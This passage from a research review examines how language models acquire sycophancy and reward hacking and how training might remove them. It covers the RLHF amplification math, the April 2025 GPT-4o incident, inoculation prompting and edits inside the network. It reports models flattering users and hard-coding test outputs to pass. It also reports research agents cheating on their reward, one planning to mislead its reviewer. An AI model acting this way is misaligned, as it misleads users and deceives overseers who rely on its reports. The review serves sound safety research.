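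Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that if most of the users' claims in a dataset are valid, a model may learn that agreement in general earns reward, even if raters reward agreement only when it is correct. They audited the labels but didn't train models on them, so they didn't test whether this happens.

### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what happens when a developer optimises against a reward that favours agreement. Under the usual RLHF objective, with $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal solution for each prompt $x$ is

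$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. (Shapira and colleagues write $e^{\beta r}$, so their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here.) Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

For example, suppose a user makes a false claim and the starting model agrees 60% of the time. If agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than corrections and $\beta$ is 0.25, each agreeing answer gets an extra factor of $e^{0.5/0.25} = e^2 \approx 7.4$. The new rate of agreement is

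$$\frac{0.6 \times 7.4}{0.6 \times 7.4 + 0.4} \approx 0.92.$$

A modest preference is enough to produce a reward advantage of 0.5. In the Bradley–Terry model, the most common method for learning rewards from comparisons, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first answer to the second. An advantage of 0.5 therefore means that people choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time.

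The starting rate matters just as much. If the model initially agreed with the false claim only 1% of the time, the same reward would raise this to about 7%. If it never agreed, the reward would have nothing to amplify. The general condition combines both factors. With $A = 1$ for an agreeing answer and $A = 0$ for a correction, the change in agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

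Among the starting model's answers, the covariance is positive if agreeing answers have larger values of $e^{r/\beta}$ on average than corrections do. Comparing the two groups' average rewards is enough to find the sign when optimisation is weak (large $\beta$), but a few very high rewards can reverse the sign when optimisation is strong.

Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.4 and the tenth scores 1.0. Agreeing answers then average 0.46. With $\beta = 1$, the share of agreeing answers falls from 60% to 59.5%. With $\beta = 0.25$, it rises to 67%, because the rare high-scoring answers become much more likely. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect the reward to reduce sycophancy.

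Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they sampled several answers from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the others.

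So the reward favoured correction on most prompts, and its overall effect depends on the mix of prompts. This fits the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues found for Claude. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy: changing an answer to suit the user and repeating the user's mistakes. But biased feedback and repeated mistakes both became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

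The derivation assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks. It also treats the bias in people's judgements as given. Shapira and colleagues use the same derivation to work out a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification, but they haven't trained a model with this penalty.

The bias can remain when a language model replaces people as the judge. Many developers now use this approach, giving the model a written list of criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write such criteria for 20 values, including supportiveness. They had selected these values because judges were likely to turn them into a preference for sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

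The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with each list of criteria for 1,000 steps, and separately with a list that favoured the opposite value. Models trained with the original lists agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposite lists. The original list produced the higher rate in all 20 pairs, and the gap grew steadily during training. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went both ways. The effect is real but small, since even a model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of tests.

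### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy suddenly getting worse is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

A few days later, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* briefly explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes made together, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

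This fits the amplification account well. In the formula, replacing part of a reward that favours correction with one that favours agreement can change the sign of the covariance. The buttons may also be an especially biased source, because users are rating responses to their own opinions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than those from independent raters, partly because users who hold a misconception tend to prefer answers that agree with it.

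OpenAI missed the problem because none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Because the trial measured approval, it would favour a model that had learned to seek approval. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers, a decision it later called wrong.

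The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It doesn't say why it chose a rollback over retraining, but the likely reasons are practical. Retraining would have required knowing which of the changes had caused the problem, and OpenAI was still investigating on 2 May. Its existing tests also couldn't have shown whether a retrained model was better.

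The incident is good evidence that post-training can make a finished assistant much more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward was the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published measurements of their separate effects.

OpenAI also says that stored memories about a user sometimes made the flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect in 14 models without changing any weights. Putting a short description of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person had little effect. Some of a deployed model's sycophancy can therefore come from what the developer puts in its prompt.

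### Sycophancy before preference tuning

None of this shows how sycophantic a model would be without preference tuning. To find out, Yang and colleagues, at Yale and Duke, tested three models whose makers have released a checkpoint from each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

They used three tests. SycEval challenges a model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions and counts how often the model switches to a wrong one. The opinion test describes a user's background and views, asks a related question and counts how often the model sides with the user, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as comforting the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise, in replies to requests for advice and similar prompts. Scores in the table are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

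| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
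| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned model. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four cases, by 4.2 points on average. SFT made a much bigger difference on ELEPHANT. For instance, OLMo 3's base model offered emotional validation in 26% of its replies to open-ended requests for advice, compared with 84% after SFT and 90% after preference tuning. People answering the same requests did so 19% of the time.

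The 92% figure is too high for the opinion test, because a model that sided with users at random would score 50%. If we count only the points above 50, Tülu 3 after SFT had 83% of the sycophancy it showed after preference tuning, and OLMo 3 after SFT had 68% of its final level.

The RLVR stage, which came after preference tuning, added 11.7 points to OLMo 3's score on the opinion test, more than half of the total rise. RLVR is supposed to reward answers that pass a check, so it isn't obvious why the model became so much more likely to agree with its user's politics. The release for this stage includes prompts and rewards but no written answers, so Yang and colleagues couldn't examine its text as they did for other stages. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase sycophancy even when ordinary preference tuning hardly does.

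An average can also hide changes within a test. When OLMo 3 replied to people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, preference tuning made it 18 points more likely to avoid direct guidance and 17 points less likely to accept their framing of events. The ELEPHANT average in the table includes neither figure.

Yang and colleagues looked for data that might teach sycophancy by scoring the training examples with a direction in each model's activations that they had linked to agreeing with the user. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores in two of the three models, but training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from SFT.

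These averages probably understate the influence of preference data. Preference tuning trains on the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer, and the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction in all three models. A small but consistent difference can have more effect than the average score suggests. The number of examples is also a rough measure of influence, because the stages use different objectives and learning rates.

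The study has other limits. All three models are small. Part of OLMo 3's preference data ranks a large model's answers above a small model's without a human choosing between them, so that part can't test the effect of a reward based on users' own votes. Models that were already preference-tuned also wrote a good deal of the SFT data. If those models flattered users, SFT could train new models to imitate them, and human preferences would still be one of the original causes of the habit.

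As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored a dataset of human preferences. It scored lower than both the SFT data and the preference data. This gives some reason to doubt that human preferences are the main source of these habits, but one dataset is too little evidence to be sure.

### Are base models sycophantic?

The base-model scores in the table are harder to interpret than the others. Base models have no chat format, so Yang and colleagues gave them plain text to continue. For SycEval, this text had "Revised Answer:" after the user's objection, which suggests that the answer should change. This may partly explain why all three base models scored higher on that test than their SFT versions.

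On ELEPHANT, only 15% to 48% of the base models' replies were coherent and addressed the user's situation, so the scores in the table exclude the rest. When asked for a one-word verdict on who was at fault in a dispute, the base models gave the same verdict almost every time, whatever the story, so these answers are very weak evidence about flattery.

The disagreement over base models began with a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, which also introduced the opinion questions. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) summarises the study as showing that RLHF increases sycophancy in models of up to 52 billion parameters. Other readers thought the same results showed a stronger effect from model size than from RLHF. Larger models were more sycophantic with or without RLHF. The largest base model was less sycophantic than its RLHF versions, but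 further RLHF steps made no consistent difference. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the questions on OpenAI's base models and reported that they were not sycophantic at any size.

A base model may agree with the views in a prompt mainly because it predicts how the text will continue, rather than to please anyone. If the text begins with a man describing his conservative views and then poses a political question, a conservative answer is likely because people tend to be consistent. Whether the model gives that answer may depend on who seems to be answering, which depends on the prompt format and the model's training data. Models from different companies could therefore get quite different scores on the same questions.

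The evidence for an effect of SFT is firmer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* compared Google's PaLM models with versions trained by instruction tuning, a form of SFT. Instruction tuning increased agreement with the user's opinions at every size tested. The researchers had expected no effect, because the tuning was meant to teach models to follow instructions rather than opinions.

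### How far the two accounts agree

The amplification account and the checkpoint study are mostly compatible. Shapira and colleagues explain how a biased reward changes a model that already agrees with users some of the time, while Yang and colleagues show that such a model usually exists before preference tuning begins. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues likewise found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and concluded that pretraining and SFT had probably contributed. They added that a reward that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out.

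Under the formula, if the reward favours correction on most prompts, preference tuning can also reduce sycophancy, as it did on SycEval for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3. GPT-4o and the open models can therefore both be typical cases, GPT-4o with a reward that favoured agreement and the open models with rewards that were roughly neutral.

How much each training stage contributes to sycophancy in commercial models remains disputed. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the checkpoint study on those models, and their developers use far more reinforcement learning and user feedback than the makers of small open models. The evidence is too limited to show that human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy, or that preference tuning hardly matters.

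A developer who adds layers to the SFT checkpoint instead of the finished assistant won't avoid most of the sycophancy. Starting from the base model might avoid most of it, but only if the developer's own SFT data are free of sycophancy, and data written by an existing chat model probably aren't.

### Why the origin of reward hacking is clearer

Reward hacking is easier to trace because a model can learn it directly by succeeding at a flawed task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and earns a reward of 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Seven honest attempts fail. The eighth doesn't solve the problem but prints the outputs that the tests expect, and it passes. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$:

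$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the hack gets a value of 2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. Training then makes the hack more likely and the honest attempts less likely. If one of the honest attempts had also passed, it would have received the same value as the hack, because the tests don't distinguish between them.

The amplification formula also applies to hacks, with $A = 1$ for a hack instead of an agreeing answer. As with agreement, the model must already produce a hack occasionally before the reward can reinforce it. The idea of cheating on a test may well come from pretraining, and a model can also copy hacks from another model's solutions during SFT. But if a particular flawed test appears only in reinforcement learning, the habit of exploiting that test must come from reinforcement learning.

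The reward is also wrong for a different reason in each case. Shapira and colleagues call a bias in a verifiable reward, such as a set of unit tests, a specification failure, because a correct checker would distinguish good outputs from bad ones. A programmer who reads a solution that exploits the tests can often see what is wrong with them. A reward model that favours agreement may have learned its raters' preferences accurately, in which case more ratings from the same people wouldn't correct it.

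This difference shrinks when a language model does the grading. If the grading criteria are poorly written, flattery can earn a high score, just as printed outputs can pass a weak test. In both cases, correcting the reward changes only what later training teaches. The habit remains in the weights, so the model may repeat it whenever a similar opportunity arises.

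## Can better data or a corrected reward train the habits out?

Further training can reduce both sycophancy and reward hacking, sometimes within half an hour on a single processor. But it tends to reduce the form of the habit that the developer trained against, and other forms can remain. The remedies in this section change the training examples, the reward or the prompts, but not the architecture.

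### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, from Google DeepMind, presents an early remedy, which teaches a model that the truth of a claim doesn't depend on who believes it. The researchers turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims. If a dataset labelled "this movie is great" as positive, they could write a true claim that the sentence is positive or a false claim that it isn't. They then added an invented professor of linguistics who agreed or disagreed with the claim, and trained the model to give the right answer either way.

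A model can learn this rule only from claims it can already judge. If it doesn't know whether a claim is true, the right answers look random, and it may learn to guess whenever a user states an opinion. The researchers therefore tested each model on 100,000 claims without the professor's opinion and dropped the ones it got wrong from its training data. After training on the filtered data, a 62-billion-parameter model rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 almost every time, even when the user endorsed them, while its answers were erratic without the filter.

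The training ran for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, and it didn't lower MMLU scores. On questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10% less often than before. The smallest model got worse on the sums and agreed with every false one. The researchers suspect that it had judged many of the claims by guessing, which would have made the filter useless.

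The benefit may also have been narrower than these figures suggest. Papadatos and Freedman write in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) that sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on survey questions about language processing, but that the improvement did not extend to philosophy or politics. The survey is the test most like the training examples, which feature a professor of linguistics. None of the examples involves praise for a bad poem, comfort for someone who has behaved badly, or a user who objects after the model has answered, so there is little reason to expect the training to fix those forms of sycophancy.

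### A penalty on agreement

The derivation by Shapira and colleagues of how a biased reward amplifies sycophancy also gives the smallest penalty that would prevent it. On prompts that contain a false claim, the developer changes the reward to

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\Big\}$$

As before, $A$ is 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects the user, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections.

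In the earlier example, agreeing answers scored 0.5 higher, $\beta$ was 0.25, and training raised agreement from 60% to 92%. The ratio $m_1/m_0$ is $e^2$, so the penalty is $\lambda = 0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$. This cancels the advantage, so agreement stays at 60%. In the example where a few agreeing answers had very high rewards, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.07, even though the average reward favoured corrections.

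Shapira and colleagues prove that ideal training with this penalty leaves the model no more likely to agree with the false claim than it was before. Of all the models that meet this condition, the trained model is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, so the penalty disturbs the other effects of preference tuning as little as possible.

The guarantee only prevents an increase in sycophancy. A model that agrees 60% of the time before preference tuning still agrees 60% of the time afterwards, and Yang and colleagues found that SFT models are already quite sycophantic. A larger penalty could reduce the habit. In the example, a penalty of about 0.95 would bring agreement down to 20%.

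Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false claims. It prevents average agreement with those claims from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Either version needs a detector for answers that agree with a false claim. Such answers are hard to detect because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support the belief by leaving something out. Training will also reinforce any bad answers the detector misses. If the detector misses mild endorsements, the model can get the full reward by endorsing false claims mildly, which is reward hacking again.

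Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a penalty of this kind. Their detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. It reads the reward model's activations while the reward model scores an answer, and produces a sycophancy score $S$ that they subtract from the reward:

$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S$$

They set $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward among answers to the same prompt.

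Papadatos and Freedman tested the penalty on comments about 300 poems. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion, and GPT-4 judged which comment was the most positive. The gap is the percentage of poems for which liking made the comment more positive than the neutral one, minus the percentage for which disliking did so. For example, 80% and 20% would give a gap of 60 points. When they picked the best of up to 32 comments, the gap grew with the number of comments to choose from under the ordinary reward but shrank with the penalty.

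The experiment shows that the corrected reward gives higher scores to less sycophantic comments. It doesn't show that training on that reward would remove the habit, because picking among answers doesn't change the model's weights. The researchers also left the trade-off between control and performance for later work.

### Removing the comparisons behind a bad reward

A developer can also try to remove the misleading comparisons from a reward model that has already learned from them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, do this in three steps:

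1. They collect bad answers from the tuned model and look for the comparisons that led to each one. They represent a comparison by subtracting the reward model's internal vector for the rejected answer from its vector for the preferred answer. They then search for a set of these differences that lies close to the bad answer's vector and has a weighted average equal to it, or as near to it as the data allow.
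2. They train the reward model to make those comparisons less likely, the reverse of its original training.
3. They fine-tune the language model on the corrected reward for prompts it had answered badly, while a limit on KL divergence keeps its answers to other prompts close to what they were.

The third step limits changes only on prompts where the developer was satisfied with the model's responses, unlike an ordinary KL penalty, which applies to all prompts. The model can therefore change freely on the prompts where it went wrong. This works better when the developer can clearly separate the two groups of prompts.

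Liu and colleagues report that the method improves on ordinary RLHF, but they designed it for unsatisfactory answers in general. Sycophancy could be harder to remove because the method identifies bad answers by their low scores from public reward models, and Shapira and colleagues found that such models often score agreement with a false claim above a correction. Many sycophantic answers would therefore pass as good ones, and the KL limit would preserve them. The bias may also be a slight preference spread over thousands of comparisons, as it seems to be in HH-RLHF. If so, removing a small set of comparisons wouldn't help much.

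### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the flawed training answers but adds an instruction to produce the flaw to the training prompt. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model, and hopes the model has learned to misbehave only when told to, rather than in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on sycophancy with Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model. They trained it on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user proposed a correct solution, and the model praised the user, confirmed the solution and worked through the steps. Because the user was always right in training, the model also learned to confirm wrong solutions. In the inoculated version, each training prompt also stated that the user's solution was correct. Most such instructions made the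 model less likely to confirm wrong solutions later, on this task and on others, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the trained task.

The likely reason is that training changes a model less when the training answer is already probable. In SFT, the update to a token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose the model would normally confirm the user's solution with probability 0.2, so the update is proportional to 0.8. If the prompt has already said that the solution is correct, the probability might be 0.95, which reduces the update to a sixteenth of that size. The instruction raises the probability of the mathematical steps much less, so the model still learns them.

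Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, propose this explanation and give some evidence for it. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but often still in capitals. In another experiment, they invented an association between a persona and a writing style. Naming the persona in the training prompt worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the association, so the prompt has to make the model expect the behaviour.

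The method also works against reward hacking. Wichers and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2-7B, only on programming solutions that cheated by hard-coding the expected test result. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions than before training, apparently because it had learned format and syntax from the cheating examples. Unrelated instructions, such as one against using C#, worked much less well.

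In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so an inoculation prompt also changes the answers it is trained on. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, hacked the reward nearly every time with the prompt and almost never without it. A model that hacks the reward on almost every attempt produces few honest solutions to learn from, so this could be a poor way to teach the intended skill.

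The exact wording of the instruction can matter a lot. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Training with instructions to praise the user reduced later praise but mostly didn't reduce agreement with wrong solutions, so one inoculation may cover only one form of sycophancy. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that produces the most bad behaviour when tested before training. This test predicted success moderately well in three settings and very well in a fourth (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90), but it failed for Qwen2-7B, which doesn't reliably follow instructions.

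Inoculation requires knowing the habit in advance, and preliminary tests suggest that it protects less well in longer training. It also made two of the six models more willing to misbehave on request. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that system prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could bring bad behaviour back, even when those prompts were harmless or had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own answers or on answers with written reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic's use of inoculation in production reinforcement learning, which probably involves both.

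Where the permission to cheat appears may matter too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses training prompts that describe specific hacks and, in one version, call hacking "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". It also reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not inoculate a model against the broader misbehaviour that learning to hack can cause.

All these experiments tested ways to stop a model from learning a habit, not ways to remove one it already has. Someone who adds layers to a base model and then trains it on answers from an existing assistant could use inoculation to keep the model from copying the assistant's flattery. If an assistant already flatters people, inoculation would mainly keep further training from making the flattery worse.

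### What laboratories have measured

OpenAI corrected the reward for GPT-5 by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the scores as a training signal, according to the model's August 2025 system card. On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early measurements of real use, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

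In a 2026 *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues compared models with people instead of with earlier models. The eleven models tested affirmed users 49% more often than people did. If people affirmed the user in 40 of 100 cases, the models would do so in about 60. The two results are compatible, since a company can cut its model's sycophancy score by two thirds and the model can still affirm users too readily.

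*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, is the most detailed recent test of how far further training can go. For each of ten faults, including sycophancy and reward hacking, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched in parallel for ways to fix the fault in a small open model. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one H200 processor, but could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

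The agents tried to raise a score based on how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark $b$:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

For example, a rise from 40% to 55% closes 25% of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its geometric mean is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 27%. This forces the agents to look for methods that work on every benchmark.

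The sycophancy tests covered changing an answer to suit the user, biased feedback, and verdicts on people's behaviour in personal disputes. Of the proposed methods, 98% trained the small model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated, an approach that builds on Google DeepMind's synthetic data. The best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw, in which users built false assumptions into their questions and pushed back over several turns.

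In follow-up runs that tested which parts of the system mattered, the complete system closed 23% of the sycophancy gap in one comparison and 29% in another. Most of the measured sycophancy therefore remained, at least in a 2-billion-parameter model with half an hour of training.

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly lowered MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval scores, but the check was loose. They used 200 or 300 questions from each benchmark and rejected a model only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay below the original's, so a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points to fail. IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the method for reward hacking lost 10 points on GSM8K. The researchers acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but can't show that capabilities are unchanged.

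In a smaller experiment with a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke another and a judge scores the conversation. The result doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of Anthropic's process, because the checkpoint had already had some supervised alignment training and the audit covered only the ten faults the data were meant to fix.

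Monitoring found that the agents cheated to raise their reward in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent planned to imitate the format of a sycophancy test in its training data and to tell the reviewer that this was a generic pattern. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research can also look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing faults that public benchmarks can measure, but their results can only be as good as those benchmarks.

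### Overcorrection

The easiest way for a model to stop agreeing with false claims is to agree less with everything. Suppose 80 of every 100 users who state a belief are right, and a model agrees with 95% of the true beliefs and 60% of the false ones. It disagrees with 4 true beliefs and agrees with 12 false ones, so it gives 16 wrong responses. Training then lowers the two rates to 80% and 30%. The model now disagrees with 16 true beliefs and agrees with 6 false ones, which makes 22 wrong responses, although a test that uses only false beliefs would show sycophancy falling by half.

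Several of the tests in this section couldn't detect whether a model had learned to disagree too often. The Google DeepMind researchers used only false sums, so a model that always answered "disagree" would have scored perfectly. They considered adding true sums but found that the models, especially small ones, couldn't reliably recognise them as true even without a user's opinion. The agreement penalty avoids the problem in theory because it applies only to false claims. But if the detector mistakes a true claim for a false one, training will penalise the model for agreeing with it.

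A model can also become cold. A model that was equally harsh about every poem would look free of sycophancy in Papadatos and Freedman's test, because its feedback would not differ between poems the user liked and disliked. A model that never offered emotional validation would be less supportive than people, who sometimes offer it when they give advice. A better target is what a sensible person would say, which means testing valid and invalid claims separately and checking that the model can still give encouragement when it is deserved.

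### Why one benchmark is not enough

The same training can reduce one form of sycophancy and increase another. During its training, SmolLM3 became less likely to abandon a correct answer but more likely to side with a user's opinions, so testing for only one of these behaviors would give a misleading account of the model.

Training against a benchmark makes its score even less informative. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise just one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Scores on several benchmarks can also be misleading. In one run on sycophancy, the researchers required the agents to propose more original methods. The winning method scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the methods from ordinary runs, but it did worse in open-ended conversations using Petri.

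## Can the habits be corrected inside the network or by an added module?

An added module can reduce sycophancy if its training penalises sycophancy, but adding layers alone does not. The techniques that preserve a model's existing abilities when layers are added also preserve its sycophancy. Researchers have had some success with smaller interventions, such as retraining a few dozen attention heads, editing one weight matrix or subtracting a fixed vector from the residual stream.

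### Why added layers keep the old habit

Suppose a chat model gives up a correct answer 95% of the time when a user objects, and a developer inserts a new block that initially outputs zero. The enlarged model gives in just as often. If the developer freezes the old weights, they keep producing whatever internal signal makes the model give in, and only the new block can change how often it does so.

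Whether the block corrects the habit depends on the training loss. Legal documents contain no users who object to correct answers, so training on them neither rewards nor penalises the habit, and any change in it is a side effect. Conversations written by an existing assistant may contain flattery, which the block will learn to reproduce.

A KL penalty applied to all prompts makes a habit harder to correct. If training cut the rate of giving in from 95% to 27%, the KL divergence on that decision would be about 1.1, compared with zero if the habit were left unchanged.

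If the loss favours the honest answer, the added block can learn to give it. But the frozen layers below still produce the old signal, so the block has to cancel it, and the finished model contains both the habit and its correction.

### A layer that subtracts agreement

Let $d$ be a direction of length one in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to agree with the user. The product $h\cdot d$ measures how far the stream $h$ points that way. A corrective block could compute

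$$h' = h - k\,(h\cdot d)\,d$$

where $k$ is a trainable number that starts at zero. Suppose an objection from the user gives $h\cdot d = 4$, and the model's score for agreeing exceeds its score for holding firm by $h'\cdot d - 1$. With $k = 0$ the difference is 3, so the model agrees 95% of the time. With $k = 0.75$ it agrees half the time, and with $k = 1$, 27% of the time.

Training on one example in which the model should not agree gives a gradient on $k$ of $-0.95 \times 4 = -3.8$. A step size of 0.1 moves $k$ to 0.38, which lowers agreement to 81%. On text where the stream has no component along $d$, the gradient is zero and $k$ does not change.

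This subtraction can remove too much or too little. If the user's objection is right, the stream may also have a component of 4 along $d$, and subtracting with $k = 1$ would make the model reject the valid objection 73% of the time. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separate sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise and from genuine agreement, and argue that different mechanisms produce them. Subtracting a direction that leaves genuine agreement intact might therefore leave the praise intact too. For example, if another form of sycophancy adds a vector of length 5 with a component of 3 along $d$, the subtraction removes that component and leaves a vector of length 4.

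Later layers can also restore what the block removed, because the user's objection is still in the prompt and they can attend to it again. If they add 3 back along $d$, agreement rises from 27% to 88%. This is plausible because *When Truth Is Overridden* traces sycophancy to a shift in output preference in the late layers, followed by a deeper divergence in the model's representations.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found a similar problem in Gemma-2, an open Google model. They used persona prompts to produce three kinds of sycophancy, driven by warmth, approval-seeking or fear of conflict, in 948 situations involving social pressure. Adding the main directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour, compared with 86% for warmth and only 40% for fear of conflict. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run had less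 than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model stores the behaviour redundantly. However, they compared removing the directions with zeroing a whole layer, which is so extreme that any smaller change looks slight. They also removed the directions only at the last token of one layer, so later layers could still get the information from other tokens. The result shows that a direction can be enough to cause sycophancy without being necessary for it.

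None of the studies discussed here tests a corrective block, meaning full layers inserted into a large chat model to remove sycophancy. They retrain existing parts, edit weights or add a fixed vector, so they give only indirect evidence of how well new layers would work.

### Retraining a few attention heads

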